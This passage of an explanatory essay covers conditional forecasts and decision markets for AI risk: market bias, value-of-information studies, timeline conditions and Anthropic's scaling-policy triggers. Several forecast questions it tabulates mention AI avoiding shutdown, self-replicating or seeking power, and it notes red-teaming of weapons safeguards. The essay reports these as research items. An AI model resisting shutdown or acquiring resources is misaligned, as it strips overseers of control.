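Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, then turned the coins into a real market. Under its rules, everyone would learn the truth about coin B 24 hours before trading closed. According to Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders at first priced coin B far above coin A, although they knew that A was more likely to land heads. Once they learned what coin B was, the prices became accurate, in time for the decision.

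Hanson replied that the bias arises only if new information appears after traders set a price and before someone makes the decision. If no information can appear in between, coin B should sell for 59 cents and coin A will win.

A reader of Dynomight's post also thought the problem was limited. The reader imagined a market for cancer treatments in which amputating the left leg might be the best option in the 1% of cases where scans give a particular result. Before the scans, traders can safely overpay for amputation because they will probably get a refund. But if their bids were about to make it the winner, anyone who thought it wouldn't work would sell. The prices of unlikely options would be too high, but the best option might still rank first.

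Dynomight's second version of the coin market is harder to answer. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes immediately and a 1-in-30 chance that everyone learns whether coin B always lands heads, so either event is equally likely to come first. If the market closes first, coin B is flipped and has a 59% chance of landing heads. If people learn about the coin first, it is flipped only if it always lands heads. Buyers therefore avoid a refund 50% + 29.5% = 79.5% of the time and win 59% of the time, so the contract is worth 59 / 79.5 = 74 cents, which keeps coin B ahead of coin A until the decision.

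Choosing coin B lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here. But if coin B's chance of heads were 45%, the same arithmetic would give it a price of 62 cents, and the market would reject a coin whose chance of heads is 15 points higher.

Hanson accepts that prices in this version are badly biased and advises, "Don't do that." If the date of a decision is uncertain, the organisers could run a new market just before each possible date, with "wait" as a third option. This should work for coins, but it would be much harder for a government that may have to respond to a crisis at any hour.

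### Remedies and what they cost

Chen and colleagues show that a decision market can reward honesty regardless of what the experts believe only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The decision maker must also divide each score by the chance of choosing that option. If the energy company follows the forecasts 95% of the time and does the opposite 5% of the time, scores for the less favoured option are multiplied by 20.

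The honest expert now has a 5% chance of being scored on solar, but that score is multiplied by 20, so the expected reward is 2/9, or about 0.22. The liar can also expect 0.22 for solar but loses 0.32 on average for the false forecast about wind, and so expects to lose 0.10 overall. The same weighting fixes the coin market, because the rare flips of a tails-only coin B count enough to bring its price down to 59 cents.

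The company has a 5% chance of having to choose the option it considers worse. It could reduce this to 0.1%, but then scores for the unfavoured option would count 1,000 times as much, and experts' pay would depend mostly on rare, enormous gains or losses. A company might accept choosing between power stations at random, but a government seems very unlikely to decide whether to sign a treaty that way.

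In *Decision Selection Bias* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that an organisation randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept, since dropping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without the change. A reader asked whether the market would have to be conditional on the rejection being random.

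In the treaty example, if a lottery blocked 5% of the treaties that governments wanted to sign, the forecast for "no treaty" would rise only from 5.3% to 5.9%, because most cases without a treaty would still be low-danger. A forecast for "no treaty because of the lottery" would be 31%, compared with 16% for signed treaties, which correctly shows that signing halves the risk. But the lottery would block a treaty in only 1.6% of worlds, so that forecast would be void 98% of the time. Hanson's version should do better when the market itself makes the decision and a proposal is almost certain to pass, since nearly all rejections would then be random.

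Hanson's other remedies are meant to give traders the same information as the decision maker. Insiders could trade, and the organisation could announce exactly when it will decide. If traders knew how dangerous AI was, the conditional forecasts would be either 20% and 40% or 1% and 2%, and the treaty would look helpful in both cases. But officials would have to reveal through their trades what they know, and some of it may be secret. Hanson thinks this bias rarely reverses the advice, and says he deliberately chose a worst case as his example, in which a board decides whether to fire a chief executive.

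Two other methods avoid random choice. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on a proxy, something observable whichever option is chosen. For the energy company, this might be wind speed and sunshine at the proposed sites. A good proxy is much harder to find for an AI treaty than for a wind farm. Chen and colleagues also show that a decision maker can get an honest recommendation from a single expert by tying the expert's pay to the result. However, the recommendation doesn't include probabilities, and the method doesn't combine the knowledge of many people.

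For questions that can never resolve, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend "reciprocal scoring". The organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The teams could forecast the effect of a treaty that nobody signs and get their scores within days. But the scores would measure agreement rather than truth, so a mistake that both teams made wouldn't lower their scores. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that markets which settle themselves in a similar way reward honesty only if participants share a common prior, meaning that they would agree if they had the same information. Forecasters of AI risk would probably disagree even then.

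The simplest remedy is to ask the causal question. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes an AI forecasting tool with one function for conditions the user only learns about and another for choices the user controls. Having separate functions makes the intended meaning clear, but the tool still has to estimate the effect of each choice, and nobody will observe the outcomes of the choices the user rejects.

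Dynomight still favours using more conditional markets, provided people treat them, like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence about a decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* likewise says that basing real decisions on anything like a prediction market is a hard problem.

### Testing accuracy and coherence

We can check a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* describes forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned from the forecasting company Hypermind in 2020. Participants predicted five US indicators, including COVID deaths, GDP and the S&P 500, for the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, both if Donald Trump won the 2020 election and if he didn't.

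At most ten of the group's forecasts could therefore be scored, all of them conditional on Trump losing. They concerned the same country during and after the same pandemic, so they provide much less evidence than ten unrelated forecasts would. Even perfect scores couldn't show that the forecasters understood what difference the election made.

The US intelligence community's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* programme also tested forecasts against real events. The same limit applies to any conditional forecasts in such a programme, and to questions like those in Metaculus' *Conditional Cup*. Asking more questions with different conditions would help to measure forecasters' accuracy on the branches that happen, but measuring their accuracy about causes would require something like a randomised trial. If a treaty cut the risk from 13.4% to 6.7%, researchers would need about 310 randomly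 chosen cases with a treaty and 310 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Coherence is much easier to check, since there is no need to wait for an outcome. By the law of total probability, the overall forecast must lie between the two conditional ones. A forecaster who gives an incident a 16% chance with a treaty, 5% without one and 20% overall has made a mistake, however likely the treaty is. If the overall forecast is 8.5%, the three forecasts imply about a 32% chance of a treaty, and the forecaster can check whether that seems right.

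Some of the economists surveyed about AI's effects failed such checks. But passing a check shows only that the answers are consistent with each other. The treaty forecasts of 16% and 5% are consistent but still misleading.

### Hidden conditions in AI timelines

Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post, they called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI, which would make that assumption false. If they persuade people to do so, the forecast will be void, though many readers will probably remember it as wrong.

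How much the assumption matters depends on how likely a slowdown is. The table extends the earlier example of a forecaster who gives this milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. The first row shows the chances for later years without a slowdown. With a slowdown, the chances are 18% by the end of 2028, 26% by the end of 2029, 34% by the end of 2030 and 42% by the end of 2031. The other rows average the two forecasts, weighted by the probability of a slowdown. All these numbers are invented.

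| Chance of a slowdown | By end of 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 80% | 88% | 92% | 94% | 2027 |
| 20% | 50% | 68% | 76% | 80% | 84% | 2027 |
| 40% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 69% | 73% | 2028 |
| 60% | 30% | 43% | 51% | 57% | 63% | 2029 |
| 80% | 20% | 30% | 38% | 46% | 52% | 2031 |

With a 20% chance of a slowdown, the median year is still 2027, but the year by which arrival is 80% likely moves from 2028 to 2030. If a slowdown is more likely than not, "probably in 2027" is no longer true as an unconditional forecast. To adjust a conditional date for this risk, readers need the probability of a slowdown and the forecaster's dates if one happens.

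The distinction between learning that a condition is true and making it true matters here too, because a slowdown is probably more likely if AI is advancing quickly. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI is on a fast track, which leads to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone intervenes, and a 40% chance that it is on a slower track, which doesn't lead to one that year. Suppose also that companies or governments slow development in half of the fast cases and a tenth of the slow ones, and that any slowdown delays the milestone beyond 2027.

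One person could consistently give three different probabilities for arrival in 2027. The unconditional chance is 30%, but it would be 60% if nobody could intervene. Someone who learns only that nobody did intervene should give 45%, since the lack of a slowdown suggests that progress wasn't so fast. With a 0.30 chance of arrival without intervention and a 0.36 chance of neither arrival nor intervention, the calculation is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.36) = 45%.

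The law of total probability requires the 45% figure. The chance of no slowdown is 66%, so the correct calculation is 66% × 45% = 30%. It is easy to use 60% by mistake, which gives 40%, and this is too high. A forecaster would also score best by answering 45% to a conditional question on a forecasting site. Lifland and colleagues presumably mean something closer to the 60%, because the methods they describe extrapolate technical progress rather than politics. The table's simple average is right only if its "no slowdown" curve shows what the forecaster would believe after learning there was no slowdown.

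Their forecast draws on models with further conditions. In one method, they kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, to match METR's estimate. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This condition should be read as "if we learn", because it is meant to take account of new evidence. But the date is only as reliable as METR's estimate, and it moved later when they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2 times in May. Another method, a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can keep AI progress accelerating.

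When forecasts assume different conditions, it can be hard to tell whether the forecasters really disagree. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project. He says timelines would be longer if companies or governments acted together to slow development, so he, like the project, seems to assume they won't. If so, the disagreement is real, but if his figure already allowed for a slowdown, he and the project could have the same view of the technology.

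The word "substantial" is also open to interpretation. One reader might count a two-month pause at one company, while another might not. To resolve cleanly, the question would need to say how long a slowdown must last, which companies it must cover, and that it must begin before the milestone. Otherwise, a forecaster whose date passes could blame the miss on almost any slowdown.

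## Which near-term questions would change a long-range forecast?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to use it, but conditional forecasts can show which earlier events ought to change it. A forecaster can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 twice, once for each possible answer to a yes-or-no question that resolves by 2030. The question is worth watching if the two probabilities are very different, and uninformative about the catastrophe if they are the same. A question's value of information is how much the forecaster expects its answer to improve the long-range forecast.

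### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives a long-run event a 5% chance and thinks there is a 20% chance that a warning sign will appear by 2030. They will raise the 5% to 15% if the sign appears and lower it to 2.5% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%.

Someone who believes a probability q, and says so, expects a Brier score of q(1 − q).

| What the forecaster knows | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
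|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the sign | 5% | 0.0475 |
| The sign appeared | 15% | 0.1275 |
| The sign didn't appear | 2.5% | 0.0244 |

The average score after learning whether the sign appears is 0.2 × 0.1275 + 0.8 × 0.0244 = 0.0450, an improvement of 0.0025. Knowing whether the event will happen would improve the score by the full 0.0475, so learning about the sign gives about 5% of that improvement. The share is small even though the sign triples the risk, because the sign probably won't appear, and if it does, the event still has an 85% chance of not happening.

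The improvement also equals the average squared change in the forecast, 0.2 × 0.10² + 0.8 × 0.025² = 0.0025. A valuable question therefore needs a reasonable chance of producing a large change. Asking about a sign that would raise the estimated risk from 5% to 50%, but has only a 0.1% chance of appearing, would give less than half a percent of the improvement that comes from knowing the outcome for certain.

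### The Institute's measure

The Forecasting Research Institute bases its measure on the logarithmic score instead. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, define the value of information as

P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U)),

where C is the near-term event, U is the long-run one, and

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D(p, q) is how much a forecaster expects to gain by saying p instead of q when p is the right probability. The Institute then divides the result by the value of knowing for certain whether U will happen, which gives a percentage of the maximum.

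In the example, this is 0.0204 / 0.1985, or about 10%, twice the figure from the Brier score. The difference can be much larger when the probabilities are small. One superforecaster in the study gave a sign a 0.5% chance of appearing and would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it did. That sign scores 25% of the maximum on the Institute's measure but only about 5% using Brier scores. The Institute's measure depends heavily on distinctions like that between 0.1% and 0.01%, which people find very hard to make.

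### Asking experts what would change their minds

McCaslin and colleagues looked for questions that would be informative about human extinction, which they defined as AI causing the world's population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee chose the best event and said what the probability would become if it happened. Interviewees then did the same for later dates, building a path of increasingly strong warnings called a conditional tree.

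The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions with resolution rules. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used their answers to help choose a smaller set for more careful rating. The superforecasters then rated 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The table shows the five best from the interviews and the two best from the sites.

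| Question | Source | Average share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
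| By 2050, developers try to shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| By 2030, experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and fairly cheap | Interviews | 1.37% |
| By mid-2027, OpenAI says it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Sites | 0.28% |
| Before 2030, an AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test | Sites | 0.27% |

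Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites (p = .025). For questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### A small panel and no outcomes

The 2030 questions from the interviews were nine times as informative as the sites' questions, but they still averaged only about 1.2% of the maximum. The comparison also favoured them, because the researchers chose most of them for their promising early scores and the sites' questions for their popularity. Popular questions are often interesting for their own sake, and nobody wrote these to predict extinction. The result shows that people who look for informative questions can find better ones than the most popular, but not that all 75 would be nine times as informative.

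With so few raters, one person can also have a large effect. Most of the 3.55% for the question about AI shutting people out of money and voting comes from one superforecaster, whose answers scored 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without that score, the ninefold advantage would shrink to about sixfold.

The ratings weren't very stable either. The question about deep-learning revenue ranked second among the 2030 questions, but it had a value of zero in every superforecaster's one-minute answers.

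Eleven experts also rated some of the questions, and their priorities differed from the superforecasters'. Their top question was whether there would still be no AGI system with good evidence of alignment by 2070, which scored 14.7% with them and 0.37% with the superforecasters. Only four to six experts answered each question, and the Forecasting Research Institute warned against relying too much on any one number.

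A more basic limitation is that value of information measures what forecasters *expect* to learn. A question can score highly even if they are wrong about how its answer bears on the long-range outcome. McCaslin and colleagues had no outcomes against which to check their raters' beliefs about AI. Even after the 2030 questions resolve, forecasters won't know how well the answers predict what happens by 2100.

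### Two groups look for a crux

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried to find questions that would bring two opposing groups closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts, and the 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. All 22 forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100.

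The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The project produced about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, then developed four questions for forecasts that took about an hour.

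This work barely changed the forecasts of catastrophe. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI risk. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the forecasts moved so little.

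The table gives the median value of some of the best questions, as a share of the maximum.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology capable of causing extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |
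| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 0% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | under 0.01% | 2.04% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 0.01% | 1.51% |

Each group's best question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. That is sensible, since those people would presumably have seen important new evidence, but it gives a government little idea of what to look for in AI itself. Some much-discussed questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment.

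Individual participants' best questions were worth more, with a median of 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. These figures are probably too high, because each participant's best question was the highest of more than 30 rough estimates.

### How much could the best crux settle?

The question about evaluations of dangerous capabilities was the most promising for bringing the groups together. It asked whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models had all three abilities in the table. It was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions.

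Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Catastrophe by 2100, now | If evaluators find the abilities | If they don't | Chance that they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% | 15% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 31.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 | |

A yes would push them further apart, and a no would bring them closer. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two chances of a yes into a compromise of about 22%. With that probability, the expected gap is 21.7 points, so the answer would close about one point of a gap of nearly 23. (They report 21.48 points, because they take a 5.35% reduction calculated on a logarithmic scale and apply it to the gap in percentage points.)

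Even that one-point drop depends on using the compromise probability. With Yael's own 31.5% chance of a yes, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. Yael's two conditional forecasts must average out to Yael's present one, so Yael can't expect to move towards Blake. Blake thinks a yes is less likely, so Blake expects Yael to become less worried and the gap to average 20.9 points.

Suppose Alice gives extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. The growth question is a perfect crux because they disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so by 2031 they will almost agree about extinction. Blake and Yael would still be far apart if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, with forecasts of 0.22% and 30.5%. Like the economists who disagreed about the effects of rapid AI progress, they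 disagree mainly about what would follow.

### Why 2030 won't settle the argument

A forecaster who starts with a very low probability can't expect to raise it much. If someone's current estimate is 0.1%, they can give at most a 10% chance to ever raising it to 1%, because otherwise their average future estimate would exceed 0.1%. The sceptics' median forecast would rise to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, but they gave such incidents only about a 0.2% chance.

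The groups also wanted different evidence. If experts agreed on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the concerned group's median would drop from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%. Sceptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments and wanted to see AI do something dangerous.

Even when both groups cared about a question, they could read the same answer differently. One sceptic pointed out that an AI might barely have the three dangerous abilities, and that finding them would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards. Some concerned participants also thought it would be reassuring if evaluators caught the problem by 2030, but others took it as a sign that dangerous AI would arrive sooner. "Avoiding being shut down" is also ambiguous, since it could mean starting new copies on rented computers or breaking into heavily defended ones.

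People can even change their minds about whether an event would raise or lower their forecast. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on a question about increasingly deadly AI incidents, their median estimate of the risk if the incidents happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a more carefully written version, the median was 17%, well below their starting estimate, perhaps because they had thought more about how governments would respond.

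Asking about one event at a time also doesn't measure how several together would change a forecast. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about every combination of four warning signs, two for 2030 and two for 2050. The group's average estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its current level if all four appeared and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about combinations, so their results can't show how much of the gap several surprises together would close.

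The 70 years between 2030 and 2100 probably matter most. The experts in the conditional trees study rated questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 at 5.9% of the maximum on average, compared with 0.63% for questions resolving in 2030.

### More agreement over a thousand years

The two groups in the adversarial collaboration gave much more similar forecasts over longer periods. These forecasts cover a wider set of bad outcomes, in which AI causes extinction, halves the human population or drastically lowers human wellbeing. The table gives each group's median answers.

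| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| A bad outcome before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| A bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| A bad outcome between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| A bad outcome at any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

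(The sceptics' answers for the three periods add up to about 40% rather than 30%, because medians of different questions needn't add up.)

Much of the disagreement seems to be about when AI will cause serious trouble. The sceptics thought that even AI with very broad abilities might lack physical skills, leave many important tasks to people or never come into wide use. Nobody can observe by 2030 whether these obstacles will last until 2045 or 2450.

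The groups may still disagree about extinction, since a fall in wellbeing is a much milder outcome. Their disagreement about the period before 2100 is also not only about whether a few people would survive. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%.

### Do people update as they said they would?

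People who make a conditional forecast implicitly commit to changing their minds in a particular way once they learn whether the condition was met. McCaslin and colleagues suggest testing this by surveying their participants again after the 2030 questions resolve. So far, the two studies contain only hints about whether people follow through.

One hint is that some concerned participants became less worried as governments paid more attention to AI. This fits the group's conditional forecasts, in which the median risk was 18% if a specified set of AI regulations passed and 28% if it didn't. But governments can pay attention without passing regulations, so this was at most a step in the predicted direction.

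Two of the seven superforecasters who considered combinations of warning signs raised their estimates of extinction risk between July 2023 and early 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five didn't change theirs. Both increases were roughly fourfold, more than the average change that superforecasters had predicted for 13 of the 15 events in the study's main ratings. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the exercise itself may have caused them. People may therefore revise a long-range forecast substantially for reasons that none of the chosen questions cover.

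In 2023 the median concerned participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematics problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. The AI-generated proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 is novel in the everyday sense, though the question's exact rules may differ. But the participants had said that such an achievement would hardly change their view of the risk. The concerned group's median risk estimate was 20% if it happened and 24% if it didn't, and the sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%. A participant who became much more worried because of the proof would be departing from what the typical participant had predicted.

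The question about dangerous capabilities can't resolve "no" until its deadline of 31 December 2030 has passed. Most of the expected agreement between the groups comes from a "no", which would make the concerned group less worried. An early check could therefore find the groups further apart even if everyone were updating as planned.

A check in 2031 would have a different problem, because a conditional forecast made in 2023 averages over everything else that might happen by 2030. Suppose evaluators find no dangerous abilities, and a participant whose conditional forecast for that case was 23% now says 10%. Seven years of other news could easily explain the difference. In a better test, participants would give both conditional forecasts again shortly before the answer was known, and a new estimate soon afterwards. A comparison group would give estimates twice without learning the answer,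 to show how much people's estimates change anyway.

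## Which form of question serves which decision?

A revised forecast matters to a decision maker only if it changes which action is best. A rise from 1% to 15% may make no difference, while a rise from 19% to 21% may reverse the decision. Different decisions also depend on different forecasts. Whether to prepare for an event depends on the chance that it happens within the planning period, so that decision needs a whether question with a deadline. When to start preparing depends on how long preparation takes and on the chance that the event happens before preparation is finished. Choosing between options requires causal conditional forecasts, which estimate the effect of adopting each option.

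### One median, two decisions

Suppose that in December 2026 a company is planning a permanent safeguard against some kind of AI accident, and building it will take three years. For those three years, the company can buy a temporary safeguard that costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 5 units if the accident happens before the end of 2029. If the chance of an accident in that period is p, the temporary safeguard saves 5p units on average, so it is worth buying if p is above 20%.

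The company asks two forecasters, Ruth and Karl, when the accident will happen. Both give a median year of 2040, but that isn't enough to decide whether to buy the temporary safeguard, because Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance of the accident by the end of 2029 and Karl thinks there is a 30% chance. The safeguard saves only 0.5 on average under Ruth's forecast, so the company shouldn't buy it, but it saves 1.5 under Karl's, so the company should.

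Conversely, a disagreement between forecasters may not affect the decision. The median answers from LEAP's experts imply about a 15.5% chance that an AI-driven incident will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2031, and those from its superforecasters imply about 17.5%. The two forecasts would lead to different decisions about a safeguard covering the same period only if the loss it prevented was between 5.7 and 6.5 times its cost.

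### When to start

The best time to start building the permanent safeguard depends on a later part of the curve. If the company starts a year late, it will be unprotected in 2030 unless it can extend the temporary safeguard. The expected loss from the delay therefore depends on the chance that the accident happens in 2030. The table's figures are calculated on the assumption that the permanent safeguard also prevents a loss of 5 and that both forecasters spread their probability evenly between 2030 and 2040.

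| | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2029 | 10% | 30% |
| Chance by the end of 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| Average saving from the temporary safeguard | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance in 2030 | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Average loss from starting the permanent safeguard a year late | 0.18 | 0.09 |

If waiting a year would make the permanent safeguard 0.1 cheaper, the company should start work on it now if it accepts Ruth's forecast, and wait if it accepts Karl's. Karl is more worried than Ruth about the next three years, but the permanent safeguard won't be ready in time to help during that period. Believing that an event may come soon can therefore be a reason to delay slow precautions, even though it is a reason to take quick ones.

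### Choosing between options

Neither forecaster's curve shows which precaution is better. Suppose the accident would cost 8 units, of which the temporary safeguard would prevent 5. For the same price, the company could launch its product more slowly, which would halve the chance of an accident. On Karl's forecast, the slower launch saves 15% × 8 = 1.2 units and the safeguard saves 30% × 5 = 1.5. On Ruth's, the slower launch saves 0.4 and the safeguard saves 0.5. The safeguard is better on both forecasts because the ranking depends on what each precaution would achieve, not on how likely the accident is.

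Sarma and colleagues argue that a 20% forecast gives decision makers little information about whether an action would change that chance. This is a good objection when the action, like the slower launch, is meant to make the event less likely. It is weaker for a safeguard that only limits the damage, because the company then needs the plain probability and an estimate of how much damage the safeguard would prevent.

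In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the risk from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a single probability of catastrophe is of limited use to the people whose choices determine the risk.

### Waiting for better information

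Decision makers can also wait until they know more. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI is on a fast track. The chance of the accident by the end of 2029 is 60% on the fast track, spread evenly over the three years, and 10% on the slow track. The overall chance is then 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%, so buying the temporary safeguard now brings an average net gain of 5 × 0.25 − 1 = 0.25.

If a test could show which track AI is on, the company would buy the safeguard only if AI were on the fast track. The value of the test depends on when the result arrives.

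| What the company does | Average net gain |
|---|---|
| Buys now without a test | 0.25 |
| Gets the result at once | 0.60 |
| Waits one year for the result | 0.36 |
| Waits two years for the result | 0.12 |

The figure for one year is 0.3 × (5 × 0.4 − 0.8). On the fast track, the accident has a 20% chance of happening in the first year, when the company has no safeguard, and a 40% chance in the following two years. The company pays for the safeguard only in the 80% of cases where the accident hasn't happened yet. Waiting one year for the result is better than buying now, but waiting two years is worse.

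McCaslin and colleagues valued questions by how much they would improve a forecast, but a test is valuable to this company only if the result could change what the company buys. A test that could raise Ruth's forecast from 10% to 15% at most would not change the purchase, so it would be worth nothing to the company, however much it improved the forecast.

Acting late does more harm in some policy areas than in others. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures on what AI systems can do, but say that workforce policy can respond to observed job losses and productivity changes. This makes sense if a government can repair most of the damage from a late retraining programme, but not the damage from an engineered pandemic. They also think investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about timelines, so a better forecast would be of little use for that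 decision.

### Dates and triggers

Anthropic uses both date-based plans, which commit an organisation to finishing something by a certain day, and trigger-based plans, which commit it to responding when a measurement reaches a certain level.

In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to develop its own method for finding ways around the safeguards that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October. A date like this is easy to check and gets slow work started, but it may be too late if AI improves faster than expected.

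Plans tied to triggers adjust to the pace of progress. Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or has substantially automated more than half of AI research, governments should reconsider any plans that assume long timelines.

A planner who uses a trigger no longer has to forecast the date of the event, but still has to forecast how long after the trigger it will come. If the response takes three years and the event usually follows the trigger by one, the plan will usually fail. The planner therefore has to ask a conditional when question, "If the trigger is reached, when will the event happen?", and compare the answer with the time the response takes. If the interval is too short, the planner can choose an earlier trigger or start the slowest work on a fixed date.

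### Anthropic's threshold

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a trigger for the automation of AI research. There are two ways to meet it. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three parts:

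- Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress, compared with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering is responsible for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

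Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency, for a 9-fold improvement overall. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity doubles what goes into research, which doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

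An earlier version of the policy also gave forecasts a role. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes that version's similar threshold, which applied if the company "observed or projected" two years' worth of growth in effective computing power within one year. The baseline was average progress from 2018 to early 2024.

By the summer of 2026 the measured speed-up was very close to the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

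On 10 November, five days after METR published an estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing is about where the company's research is heading and the earlier statement is about a single model.

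### What a forecast adds to a trigger

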